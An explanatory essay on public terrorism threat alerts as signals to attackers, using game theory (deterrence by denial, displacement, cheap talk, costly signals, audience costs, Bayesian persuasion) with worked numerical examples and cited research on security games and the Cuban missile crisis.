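# Public threat alerts as signals: when warnings deter an adversary and when they only alarm the public

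## What is a public threat alert, and whom does it address?

A public threat alert is an official statement, open to everyone, that the danger of deliberate attack has risen or stands at a named level. The best-known alerts concern terrorism. Britain uses five levels. *Threat Levels*, by the domestic intelligence service MI5, defines them by the likelihood of an attack, which is highly unlikely at "low", possible but not likely at "moderate", likely at "substantial", highly likely at "severe", and highly likely in the near future at "critical". The United States, which dropped a colour-coded scale in 2011, has two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent". The Department of Homeland Security's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* reserves "elevated" for threats that are credible but general.

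A public threat alert differs from a storm warning because the adversary can read it and change his plans. He may give up, pick another target or wait. He may also carry on as before, in which case the alert has alarmed the public without deterring him.

A public threat alert differs from three similar responses to a danger of attack: threats of retaliation, private warnings and covert preparedness. A threat of retaliation is a promise to punish an adversary if it attacks, whereas a public alert contains no such condition or penalty. A private warning goes only to the people who guard a possible target. In the American system, according to Salisbury University's *Homeland Security*, officials send some alerts directly to law enforcement or the affected part of the private sector, and others to the whole population. Covert preparedness means taking protective measures without telling the public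 or the adversary, for example by putting plain-clothes officers on a railway platform. A private warning often leads to covert preparedness, but guards may also respond with visible measures, such as concrete blocks across an entrance.

### One announcement, three audiences

On 30 April 2026 the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sets Britain's national threat level, raised it from substantial to severe. The government's notice, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), linked the rise both to a stabbing in Golders Green, in north London, and to a longer-term increase in the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups. The announcement reached three audiences and served a different purpose for each.

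The people who run defences got something close to instructions. ProtectUK (2026), which gives organisations free security advice, told businesses to review their protective plans and set the response level for buildings at "heightened". That means extra measures that an organisation can sustain, chosen to suit its own weak points and how much risk it will accept. The alert therefore improves security only as far as thousands of managers act on it, and they may act late. The Department of Homeland Security's *NTAS Process* (2011) puts protective measures after the alert in its sequence of steps, so defences may not yet have changed when an alert is announced.

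The public was asked to do much less. ProtectUK asked people to stay vigilant, to report suspicious behaviour and, if they met an attacker with a weapon, to run, hide and tell the police. MI5 describes the threat levels as a tool for the police and for security staff in critical infrastructure, and says they require no specific response from the public. It says it publishes them anyway to keep people informed and to explain why they face bag searches and airport checks. Greater Manchester Police urged residents to be "alert, not alarmed", which is hard for someone who has just heard that an attack is highly likely and has been given nothing new to do. Some people will do nothing, and some will stay away from the city centre.

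The adversary can read ProtectUK's notice as easily as a shopkeeper can, although it is not addressed to him. He learns that officials expect an attack and that venues have been advised to add protection, but not which venues took the advice. He also cannot tell whether the police know about him in particular. MI5 may reassure him on that point, since it explains that specific and reliable threat information is rare and that most judgements rest on fragments. He can see other evidence for himself, such as the extra high-visibility patrols that Greater Manchester Police had already put on the streets after the Golders Green attack, with a focus on Jewish communities.

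### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

*Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) sharply distinguishes deterring an attacker from defeating him by killing or arresting him. A defender deters an attacker by influencing his choice, so that he weighs what he could lose against what he could gain and decides not to attack.

There are two standard ways to deter an attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack less likely to succeed, for instance by hardening the target. Deterrence by punishment makes later retaliation or arrest more likely or more severe. A threat alert works mainly through denial, if it works at all, because it signals that people are on their guard.

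Researchers disagree about how much punishment can add to deterrence against terrorists. In *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) thought that threatened retaliation could no longer be the main way to contain enemies, because terrorists are hard to find, own little worth destroying, value their camps and weapons only as means to an attack, and in extreme cases may welcome death. Sin is more hopeful, pointing out that a state can pressure a third party, such as a government that shelters the group, and that the group does value some things, including its popularity and its standing with supporters. Both views leave a large role for denial.

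### The attacker's threshold

A small example shows how much work. An attacker gains 10 if his attack succeeds and loses 10 if the defences stop it. Let *p* be the chance that they stop him. He then expects

10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 10 − 20*p*.

Staying at home brings him 0. He therefore attacks when *p* is below 0.5 and stays at home when it is above.

Suppose that ordinary security gives *p* = 0.30, so the attacker expects to gain 4. After an alert, managers add guards and *p* rises to 0.45. He still expects to gain 1, so he attacks. The alert has not deterred him, although the guards have cut his chance of success from 70% to 55%. If the alert had raised *p* to 0.55, he would expect to lose 1 and would not attack. This sharp threshold applies to a single attacker; among many who value success differently, each improvement in security would deter a few more.

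Harsher punishment lowers the threshold at which an attacker gives up. If capture is worth −20 to him instead of −10, his expected payoff is 10 − 30*p* and he gives up once *p* passes one third, so the alert that failed to deter him at *p* = 0.45 would now succeed. The would-be martyr whom Keohane and Zeckhauser had in mind minds failure much less. If failure is worth −2 to him, his expected payoff is 10 − 12*p*, and the defences must stop more than 83% of such attacks before he gives up.

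The example also assumes that better protection makes a target less attractive, which is a usual assumption in this literature but not always true. In *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack*, Mathews and Lowenberg (2012) concede that some attackers may want the prestige of hitting a heavily guarded site. For these attackers, more protection makes the target more attractive, so an alert could do harm.

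### Displacement

If the attacker also has a second target, from which he expects 2 after accounting for any guards, he compares 10 − 20*p* with 2 instead of 0. He then leaves the original target once *p* exceeds 0.4.

| Chance of being stopped at the original target | What he expects there | His choice with no other target | His choice with another target worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | Attacks | Attacks the original target |
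| 0.45 | 1 | Attacks | Attacks the other target |
| 0.55 | −1 | Stays at home | Attacks the other target |

This is displacement, in which an attacker shifts an attack to another target, time or method instead of abandoning it. The weaker alert, which seemed useless, now drives the attacker away from the original target, while the stronger one, which seemed to prevent an attack, only shifts it. An official who counted only attacks at the original target would score both alerts as successes.

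Real attackers do switch targets and methods. Mathews and Lowenberg cite the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that terrorists turned from hijackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors. Later research cited by Mathews and Lowenberg found more attacks on businesses and private individuals as governments protected official and military sites better. Sin gives the example of a group that loses its bomb-maker and takes up small arms.

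Displacing an attack can reduce a country's losses. Suppose that in the example the country loses 10 from a successful attack on the original target and 2 from the attack on the alternative. The alert then cuts its expected loss from 0.7 × 10 = 7 to 2. If the two losses were swapped, the same displacement would raise the expected loss from 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to 10. Mathews and Lowenberg study a state that chooses how heavily to guard two targets, A and B, before a terrorist observes the defences and attacks A, B or neither. When the state knows what the terrorist wants and he chooses only where to strike, it should steer him towards A exactly when B's value relative to A's is greater for the state than for him. In some cases the state should guard both targets so well that he attacks neither, and in others it should leave one unprotected.

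### What the attacker does not know

The calculation assumes that everyone knows *p*, but in practice the attacker has to guess it. In game theory, a *player* is anyone whose choices affect the result, here the attacker and the official who decides whether to issue an alert. A player's *type* is what he privately knows about himself. The official knows whether the defences are strong or weak. In Mathews and Lowenberg's model, the attacker's type is the pair of values he places on the two targets, and the state knows only how likely each pair is. An official with only that information cannot tell whether the threshold she has to beat is 0.5 or 0.4.

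A *prior belief* is the probability a player assigns to the other player's type before anything happens. Suppose weak defences stop an attack with probability 0.30 and strong ones with probability 0.55, and the attacker's prior belief that the defences are strong is 0.6. He estimates *p*, the probability that an attack is stopped, as 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.45, and he attacks.

An alert can serve as a *signal*, an observable action from which the adversary may infer the official's type. What he can infer depends on which officials issue alerts. If only those with strong defences do, the signal is *separating*: after an alert he puts *p* at 0.55 and stays at home, and after silence he puts it at 0.30 and attacks. If officials with strong and weak defences alike issue alerts, the signal is *pooling*. He learns nothing from the alert, so his estimate stays at 0.45 and he attacks, as he would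 have without it.

Either pattern lasts only if it is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices and beliefs in which no player can do better by changing only his own choice, and the beliefs fit what the players actually do. The separating pattern is clearly at risk, because an official with weak defences can see that alerts deter attackers and would like to issue one too.

### What an alert can change

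An alert can change the actual defences, the attacker's belief about them, and the public's behaviour. Each can change without the others, and each affects the attacker's calculation differently.

The real defences set the true value of *p*. They matter even to an attacker who never hears of the alert: if he believes *p* to be 0.30 when it is really 0.55, he will attack and will more often than not fail. In Sin's terms this is defeat without deterrence. It is also expensive. Pinker (2007), in *An Analysis of Short-Term Responses to Threats of Terrorism*, contrasts trained security staff, who can thwart an attack directly but cost a lot and have to stand in a particular place, with warnings, which cost little but lose effectiveness through false alarms. (Warning fatigue, a weaker response to warnings after repeated earlier ones, is one way in which that can happen.)

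The attacker's belief about *p* determines whether he attacks. If he thinks *p* is 0.55 when it is really 0.30, he stays at home and the defences go untested. Guards he doesn't know about can't deter him. Visible measures affect both the defences and his belief. Keohane and Zeckhauser give the example of the structural reinforcement of the Citigroup Center in New York. It would limit the damage from an attack and, because anyone could observe the work, it probably made an attack on that building less likely, while perhaps making one on another skyscraper more likely.

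The public's behaviour changes what success is worth to the attacker. If he wants casualties and the alert thins out the crowd, his gain may drop from 10 to 6. He then expects 6 − 16*p* and gives up when *p* is above 0.375, so even the alert for which *p* reached only 0.45 would deter him. Keohane and Zeckhauser model this idea by making an attack more likely as more people expose themselves to it. In an invented example, each person loses 5 by staying away or 100 if present at an attack, and the chance of attack is 10% with everyone there and falls in proportion as people leave. People keep coming until their expected loss from an attack equals the loss from staying away, which happens when half of them are present. If fear then drives off another fifth of the population, those who remain face an expected loss of 3 instead of 5, and those who left are no worse off than before. On these assumptions,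 some public alarm does good unless the attacker follows the crowd elsewhere.

In the same model, if the government makes an attack one fifth less likely at any given crowd size, people feel safer and start to return. They keep returning until 62.5% of them are present and each again bears an expected loss of 5, so they are no better off than before the policy. This holds strictly only when everyone finds it equally burdensome to stay away. Keohane and Zeckhauser find that government measures do help when that burden differs between people.

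This reasoning assumes that the attacker wants to harm as many people as he can, and Keohane and Zeckhauser acknowledge that many analysts doubt it. Some attackers want fear and disruption, such as a public that refuses to fly, so alarming the public adds to their gain. If alarm raises an attacker's gain from 10 to 14, his expected payoff is 14 − 24*p*, and he is deterred only if *p* exceeds about 0.58. The alert that deterred him by raising *p* to 0.55 now leaves him with an expected payoff of 0.8, so he attacks.

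## Why would an adversary believe an alert?

Because officials with weak defences would also like to deter attackers, an attacker has little reason to take an alert at face value.

The attacker from the earlier examples gains 10 from success, loses 10 from failure and stays at home if the chance of being stopped exceeds 50%. Suppose that strong defences stop 60% of attacks and weak ones 20%, that the two are equally likely, and that the defender loses 20 if an attack succeeds. Suppose also that officials lose nothing by issuing an alert and nobody can check it, which makes it *cheap talk*. Officials with strong defences and officials with weak ones would then both issue alerts, as in the pooling case. The attacker would put his chance of being stopped at 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%, expect to gain 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2, and attack.

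In this example, the natural remedy of making alerts expensive does not ensure that only officials with strong defences issue them, because officials with weak defences gain more from deterring an attack. Strong defences let through 40% of attacks, so the average loss from an attack is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Weak defences let through 80%, so the average loss is 16. Since deterrence avoids this loss, an official with weak defences will pay any price for an alert that an official with strong defences would pay.

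| Cost of an alert to the strong type | Cost to the weak type | Who would pay if attackers believed alerts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both | The attacker learns nothing and attacks |
| 6 | 6 | Both | The attacker would learn nothing, so nobody pays |
| 10 | 10 | Only the weak type | An alert would reveal weakness, so nobody pays |
| 6 | 18 | Only the strong type | The attacker believes the alert and stays at home |

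The adversary has reason to believe the alert only in the last row, where issuing it lowers the strong type's payoff by less than 8 and the weak type's by more than 16. That could happen if an alert obliged the official to put trained guards in every large station within a day. A police force with trained reserves would pay some overtime, while a force without them would have to pull officers from all its other work.

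### Alerts that an attacker can check

Alerts can also become credible if the attacker can check the defences himself. Suppose that alerts are free again and that officials issue them whether their defences are strong or weak, but that an attacker who scouts the target sees through two thirds of the bluffs and never mistakes strong defences for weak ones. Of 100 officials who issue alerts, 50 have strong defences and 50 are bluffing. Scouting exposes about 33 of the bluffers, so 50 of the remaining 67 officials, or 75%, have strong defences. An attacker who faces an unexposed alert therefore has a 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% chance of being stopped, which is exactly his threshold. If he sees through more than two thirds of the bluffs, unexposed alerts deter him, even though every official with weak defences still bluffs.

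Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, studied messages of this kind, with a detector that sometimes catches a lie. Their model ranges from cheap talk, where the detector is no better than chance, to a perfect detector that makes lying pointless. They found no equilibrium in which the sender always reveals the truth, but detectors that catch more lies encouraged more honesty than detectors that merely raise few false alarms. Their sender gains whenever the receiver guesses wrong, which is a harsher assumption than an alert requires, because an official with strong defences wants the attacker to guess right.

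An attacker can check some claims in an alert more easily than others. He can count the officers on a platform, but he can't tell by looking whether one of his friends is a police informer.

Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites a 2007 result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that cheap talk about several issues can convey information where cheap talk about a single issue could convey none. Cheap talk here means unchecked messages that require no sacrifice from the sender. It is hard to see how officials could use this result to protect targets, because an official who truthfully said which of two stations was better guarded would be directing the attacker to the other one.

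### Cheap talk about retaliation

States face a similar difficulty when they threaten to retaliate for cyberattacks. A cyber weapon usually depends on a software flaw that the other side hasn't noticed, so demonstrating the weapon ruins it. A state that claims to have a strong arsenal therefore can't prove it without losing some of its weapons.

*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, models this situation. A defender privately knows whether its capacity to retaliate is strong or weak. It can claim either, and the claim itself carries no penalty. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then receives an imperfect indication of whether an attack took place and decides whether to retaliate. A strong defender does more damage when it retaliates and gains more from retaliating against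 a real attack. Both types lose if they retaliate when there was no attack.

The model has no separating equilibrium, because if the attacker believed every claim, either the strong or the weak defender would do better by lying. It has several uninformative equilibria, in which the attacker ignores what the defender claims. Under some conditions it also has an equilibrium with noisy signals, in which a strong defender always claims strength and a weak one only sometimes does. In one numerical case, noisy signalling lowers the overall chance of attack from 77% to about 72% and the defender's expected loss from 0.36 to about 0.30. The published version, *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022), keeps the finding that noisy signals can deter.

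Under the paper's formulas, the chance of attack is about 87% after a claim of strength and 41% after an admission of weakness. The whole reduction in attacks therefore comes from the admissions, not from frightening attackers with claims of strength. The weak defender is willing to mix its claims because it does equally well either way. After claiming strength it faces more attacks, but it can then retaliate every time with less risk of hitting someone who did nothing.

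Even the overall reduction in attacks depends on which equilibrium is used for comparison. With the same numbers, the formulas also allow uninformative equilibria in which the attacker attacks 41% of the time or always. Noisy claims reduce attacks only if one of the more violent equilibria would otherwise have occurred, and the model can't predict which equilibrium would.

In a second numerical case, signalling raises the chance of attack from 26% to 73%, yet the defender's expected loss falls slightly, from 0.260 to 0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". The loss falls because the defender makes fewer mistaken retaliations and the extra attacks mostly hit the strong type of defender, which gains most from retaliating.

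Neither result applies easily to an alert about guards and barriers. Both depend on a defender who can gain from retaliating but fears doing so by mistake. In the station example nobody retaliates, so an official with weak defences always prefers fewer attacks and will always send whichever free message leads to the fewest.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Since claims alone achieve so little, a defender can try to gain credibility by accepting a loss or the risk of one. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to do this. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive before any attack, such as mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by making a public commitment that will embarrass them if they fail to honour it. The penalty that their own public would then impose is called an *audience cost*. Leaders lose the sunk costs whatever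 happens, but they incur an audience cost only if they are challenged and back down.

An alert can both sink costs, such as police overtime, and tie a government's hands, as when a minister promises armed officers at every airport. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev argues that military moves generally do both. Such moves may also have a practical purpose. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, recommended calling up 24 air reserve squadrons with 14,000 personnel. According to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), the plan for invading Cuba required the squadrons, and the call-up would also keep pressure on the Russians.

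Fearon's signals are about *resolve*, a defender's willingness to fight if challenged, while a signal of strong defences is about ability, how likely the defender is to stop an attack. Whether an expensive signal can work depends on which of the two it is meant to show.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) models a challenger who wants something that the defender holds. A resolved defender values it enough to fight for it, and an unresolved one would give it up. The model assumes that both types would fight equally well. In one numerical example, the object is worth 3 to the resolved type and 0.8 to the unresolved type, a war costs the defender 1.5, and the defender wins 60% of wars.

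If challenged, the resolved type fights and expects 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3, so deterring the challenge saves it 2.7. The unresolved type hands over the object and loses 0.8. In this example, a reputation for resolve deters 40% of challengers, so it is worth 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 to the resolved type and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the unresolved type. Only the resolved type will incur a sunk cost between 0.32 and 1.08, so a cost in that range distinguishes the two types.

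The order is reversed when an alert is meant to signal strength of defence. The official who is bluffing gains 16 from deterrence and the honest one gains 8, so any expense large enough to stop the bluffer would also stop the honest official. Troop deployments can therefore be good evidence that a state will fight, but money spent on an alert is poor evidence that its stations are well guarded, unless it pays for guards the attacker can see.

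Tied hands look more promising because a broken promise embarrasses only the official who broke it, but the penalty must be large to prevent bluffing, since an official whose bluff works avoids it. Suppose that an alert can deter 80% of attackers and that the other 20% attack regardless. An official with weak defences who promises guards she doesn't have saves 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 if attackers believe her, and she suffers the audience cost only 20% of the time, when an attack exposes her. To stop her bluffing, that penalty has to exceed 12.8 / 0.2 = 64, which is more than three times the harm done by a successful attack.

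The public also has to punish defenders for bluffing rather than for every successful attack. If it blames them whether or not the guards were in place, strong defenders incur the penalty in 40% of attacks and weak ones in 80%. Weak defenders then face twice the expected penalty per attack, but they also save twice as much when an attack is deterred, so any penalty harsh enough to stop them bluffing would also stop strong defenders from issuing honest alerts. An inquiry that established whether the promised guards had been on duty would do more for the credibility of alerts than general anger after an attack.

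It is doubtful that audience costs are ever that large. Sawada and colleagues cite several studies that find signs of audience costs in international disputes, but less evidence that these costs are usually large enough to bind a government. In their model, small audience costs let unresolved defenders bluff. Challengers then test defenders they suspect of bluffing, but some of those defenders are resolved, so wars are more common than they would be if defenders signalled by sinking costs.

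Large audience costs can also make an unresolved defender fight, because backing down has become worse than war. The nearest equivalent for an alert would be a minister who announces guards she doesn't have, then hurries to make the claim true by hiring them before anyone notices.

### Fixing the rule in advance

The main proposal in *Designing Signals for Deterrence* is that a state commit to a published rule before it learns how much it will care about a future dispute. The rule assigns an observable action to each level of resolve. Once the state learns its resolve, it must take the assigned action, but it remains free to fight or back down if challenged.

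Since the rule prevents bluffing, the action only has to be recognisable, not expensive enough to deter a bluffer. In the numerical example, a resolved state must spend at least 0.32 to be believed without a rule, but only 0.1, the smallest amount available, with one.

The rule can also reverse the meaning of the signal. If the state is more likely than not to turn out to be resolved, the rule with the lowest average cost makes the *unresolved* type spend the 0.1 and lets the resolved type do nothing, because the less likely type then bears the cost. Challengers who know the rule infer resolve from inaction and weakness from spending. If the state has an 80% chance of being resolved, signalling costs it an average of 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256 without a rule, 0.08 if the rule makes the resolved type spend, and 0.02 if it makes the unresolved type spend.

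Under the paper's technical conditions, a rule of this kind leaves the defender better off than sinking costs without one, and wars are no more frequent. The rule is also better for the defender than tied hands, unless the state can create a large enough audience cost, in which case tied hands are better.

A rule matters even more for signals of strength, because there no common price would work. In the station example, suppose that a binding rule requires an alert when defences are strong and forbids one when they are weak. The attacker believes alerts and stays at home after them, and he attacks after silence. The defender's average loss is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8. Without the rule he attacks in either case, and the average loss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 16 = 12. The rule saves 4 on average and the alert itself can be free. (A known rule could also allow some alerts to be bluffs.)

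The scheme's weakness is that an official can have a reason to break the rule. On the same figures, an official who discovers that her defences are weak can expect to lose 16 if she obeys the rule and nothing if she breaks it and the attacker is fooled. Sawada and colleagues suggest holding her to the rule through legislation that prescribes the action or automated systems that assess the situation and act on their own. They leave governments that can sometimes override their own rule for later research, though most governments presumably can.

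Committing to a signal is different from committing to a response. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga and colleagues, 2020), from which the RAND model grew, considers a defender who can commit to a retaliation plan in advance. It finds that this commitment improves deterrence, although the best plan isn't always to retaliate more after every sign of an attack.

### Readiness levels in 1962

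Sawada and colleagues suggest existing military alert systems as partial models for such a rule. Their first example is DEFCON, the American scale of defence readiness, which ties each threat level to actions specified in advance. These actions are costly, and an adversary can learn something from them.

During the Cuban missile crisis, McNamara told the president's advisers that any reduction in readiness "would be a sign to the Soviet Union", which would notice at once, and he advised against making one that day. But he also wanted Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, to stand down as soon as possible because the alert was "burning out large amounts of spare parts". The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, November 12*, shows that DEFCON 2, one step below the highest level, was still in force two weeks after the most dangerous days of the crisis.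 McNamara was planning to ask the president that week whether to modify the bombers' alert.

The episode is good evidence that readiness can serve as a costly signal and that ending an alert also sends a signal. It is weaker evidence for a binding rule, because McNamara was choosing when to lower the alert partly by considering what the Russians would conclude, and a binding rule would have removed that discretion. Sawada and colleagues claim only that such systems are building blocks.

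It was not a public threat alert either. The Pentagon kept the precautions secret from the American public until 29 November, according to a news report reproduced in Real Time 1960s' *Air Force missile crews went on maximum alert during Cuban crisis*.

Terrorism alerts differ from DEFCON in who hears them and what they measure. Britain's threat levels describe only how likely an attack is, so an attacker who wants to judge whether officials could stop him must still look at the guards.

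## Can an alert that is sometimes a bluff still deter?

A binding rule can allow some bluffs. Suppose the rule in the station example also requires an alert on one in three of the occasions when the defences are weak. Three in four alerts are then honest, which puts the attacker exactly at his threshold, where he does equally well by attacking or staying at home. If he stays at home in that case, the defender's average loss falls from 8 to 5.33.

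### Guards on two days in five

Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, worked out how much a defender can bluff and still deter an attacker. In the first stage of their game, the defender assigns guards to targets at random, and the attacker, who has learned the odds by long observation, picks a target. In the second stage, the defender, who knows whether that target is guarded today, sends the attacker a signal about it, and the attacker either attacks or withdraws. If the attacker withdraws, both sides get a payoff of 0.

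In a simpler example, guards are at the station on 40% of days and stop every attack, while every attack on the other days succeeds. The attacker still gains 10 if an attack succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, and the defender still loses 20 if it succeeds. Without signals, the attacker's expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so he attacks, and the defender's expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12.

The defender now commits to a rule. She always issues an alert when guards are present, and when they are absent she issues one two-thirds of the time, at random. Out of 100 days, 40 have guards and an alert, 40 have an alert but no guards, and 20 have neither. After an alert, the attacker knows there is a 50% chance that guards are present, so he expects to gain nothing by attacking and withdraws. When there is no alert, he knows that the station is unguarded, and he attacks. The chance of an attack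 falls from 100% to 20%, and the expected loss falls from 12 to 4.

| Alerts on days without guards | Chance of guards after an alert | Days on which he attacks | Defender's expected loss | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts on any day | – | 100% | 12 | 2 |
| Never | 100% | 60% | 12 | 6 |
| One time in three | 67% | 40% | 8 | 4 |
| Two times in three | 50% | 20% | 4 | 2 |
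| Three times in four | 47% | 100% | 12 | 2 |

Purely honest alerts do not reduce the defender's losses here, because they deter only attacks that guards would have stopped anyway. They also help the attacker, who learns which days to avoid. The entire reduction in losses comes from the bluffs, which work only because the attacker cannot tell them from honest alerts. If the defender bluffs slightly too often, the attacker ignores every alert and the reduction disappears.

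Economists call this kind of problem *Bayesian persuasion*, after a model by Kamenica and Gentzkow. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which a sender commits to a signalling rule before she learns the facts. The receiver knows the rule, updates his beliefs by the laws of probability and does what is best for him. On average, her messages cannot raise or lower his belief. In the station example, he believes that guards are present with probability 50% after an alert and 0% after silence, which average to the original 40% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0%). She can choose how to divide that 40% between the two messages, and the best division puts his belief after an alert exactly at his threshold.

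Xu and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with air marshals. Nine marshals protect 20 equally valuable flights, so each flight has a 45% chance of carrying one. On an unprotected flight, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 2. On a protected flight, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1. The attacker's expected gain is only 0.1, but that is enough to make him attack, and the defender's expected loss is 0.65. Suppose the captain announces a marshal on every protected flight and on about 82% of the others. The attacker boards, hears the announcement nine times in ten, and gives up when he hears it. The defender's expected loss falls to 0.2.

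Bluffs cannot replace guards, though. In the station example, each guarded day makes one bluff believable, so the saving is 20 times the share of days with guards, which comes to 8 at 40% coverage, 2 at 10% and nothing at zero. At 50% coverage the defender no longer needs to bluff, because the guards alone deter the attacker.

### When signals help

The main theorem in Xu and colleagues states when signals leave the defender strictly better off. Write *D*₁ and *A*₁ for the defender's and the attacker's payoffs from an attack when guards are present, *D*₀ and *A*₀ for their payoffs when guards are absent, and *E* for what the attacker expects from attacking without any signal. Signals help exactly when

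*E* × (*D*₁ × *A*₀ − *A*₁ × *D*₀) < 0.

For the station this is 2 × (0 × 10 − (−10) × (−20)) = −400, so they help.

The alerts give the defender no advantage in a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain always equals the other's loss. Suppose that she loses 10 instead of 20 from a successful attack and gains 10 from catching the attacker. The expression in brackets becomes 10 × 10 − (−10) × (−10) = 0. Without signals, over 100 days, he succeeds 60 times and she catches him 40 times, for a net loss of 600 − 400 = 200. With the rule, he attacks only on the 20 silent days and always succeeds, so she again loses 200. The alerts prevent 40 successful attacks, which saves her 400, but also 40 arrests, which would have gained her 400.

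An alert can therefore deter an attacker who stands to gain from attacking only if there are some attacks that both sides would rather avoid. If he would lose as much from being arrested as he would gain from succeeding, the defender must lose more from a successful attack than she gains from an arrest. That is surely true of most governments facing a bomber, but it may not be true of police who have spent a year building a case against a smuggling ring.

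The theorem also covers the opposite case, in which the defender lures in an attacker who would otherwise stay away. Suppose guards watch a decoy on 60% of days, and the defender gains 20 from an arrest but loses 10 if the decoy is lost. Without signals, the attacker expects to lose 2 by attacking, so he stays at home. If the defender keeps silent on all the unguarded days and two-thirds of the guarded ones, a silent day is equally likely to be guarded or unguarded. If he attacks on silent days, as the model assumes, she gains an average of 4 over all days.

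The best rule does not harm the attacker in either case. He expects 2 at the station with or without signals, and 0 at the decoy. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) calls a related scheme "openly manipulative", meaning that the attacker knows the defender designed the messages to exploit him but still does best by heeding them.

### What the attacker has to know

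These results assume that the attacker knows the rule, that the defender keeps to it, that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, and that he cannot see for himself whether guards are present.

Ties seem to be the least of these problems, since Xu and colleagues point out that a tiny change in the rule removes them. If the defender bluffs on 60% of unguarded days instead of 67%, an alert means a 53% chance of guards. The attacker then strictly prefers to withdraw, and the defender's expected loss rises only to 4.8. But she has to know his payoffs to choose a safe margin. An attacker who values success at 12 instead of 10 attacks unless the chance of guards is at least about 55%, so he would ignore the alerts under either rule, and her loss would return to 12.

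The rule itself may be harder to learn. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) study a receiver who has to infer it from experience. They find that the sender can lose more, relative to facing a receiver who knows the rule, as the receiver's correct beliefs get closer to the point where he would change his mind. The defender's best rule against a fully informed attacker puts him exactly at that point. Suppose an attacker has watched ten alerts, checked afterwards which were honest, and attacks after the next one if fewer than half were. He attacks after 38% of alerts under the two-thirds rule, but after only 8% if the defender bluffs one time in three. The defender's overall loss is still higher under the more cautious rule, 8.3 against 7.0, because it leaves more silent days, on which he always attacks.

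The hardest assumption to accept is that the defender will commit to the rule, since she is tempted to break it on days without guards. Xu and colleagues answer that attackers who catch her cheating will stop believing alerts. But losing credibility is a weak threat when attacks are so rare that attackers seldom learn which alerts were honest. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender can do equally well without full commitment under some conditions, but in other models she typically cannot.

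Timing also matters. In the two-stage game, the attacker receives a signal about his target alone after he has picked it, whereas a national threat alert reaches him while he is still choosing. Rabinovich and colleagues show that when the message comes before the attacker's choice and the placement of guards is the defender's only secret, she should reveal nothing. As with the two stations, a message that makes one flight look safer makes another look more exposed. The defender could produce any beliefs that her messages could by assigning the marshals differently and staying silent.

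Early messages can help if the defender has a second secret besides where the guard is. In one example, two rhinos graze in the lowlands on 55% of days and in the hills on the rest, and one ranger guards one of the two pastures where they are grazing. A poacher who knows only these odds expects a small gain from trying the lowlands, and the ranger's expected loss is 2.75. The ranger therefore issues a vague statement on every hill day and on about 82% of lowland days. On the remaining lowland days, the ranger lets the poacher learn where the animals are. After the vague statement, the two locations are equally likely and the poacher stays at home, so the ranger's expected loss falls to 0.5. This scheme depends on the poacher not knowing where the rhinos are, and an official who warns of terrorism may have no equivalent secret.

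### People in the attacker's role

Cooney, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, tested such signals on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online tasks. Each player took the role of an employee stealing data from company computers. Players completed five practice trials and then four rounds of 25 trials, with six different computers in each round. In each trial, the player chose a computer, sometimes saw a warning that an analyst was monitoring it, and then attacked or withdrew. Players knew how likely each warning was to be false.

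The scheme built for a perfectly rational attacker sets the bluffs so that attacking after a warning is worth nothing on average. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, who used the same game, give the formula:

chance of a bluff when nobody is monitoring = (penalty × coverage ÷ reward) ÷ (1 − coverage).

One computer in the second round offered 8 points, carried a penalty of 9 and had an analyst 37% of the time. The formula gives a 66% chance of a bluff when there is no analyst, so players who chose this computer saw a warning almost 79% of the time.

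Cooney's team compared this scheme with five others. They scored the defender on the attacks expected to succeed and gave her no credit for catching anyone.

| Warnings | Defender's result compared with the scheme for rational attackers |
|---|---|
| None | Worse |
| Share of bluffs fitted to players' behaviour, which produced more warnings | Worse |
| Three-quarters as many warnings on every computer | Better overall, worse in the last round |
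| Number of warnings fitted to each computer by a decision tree | Better overall |
| Number of warnings fitted to each computer by a neural network | Better overall and in every round |

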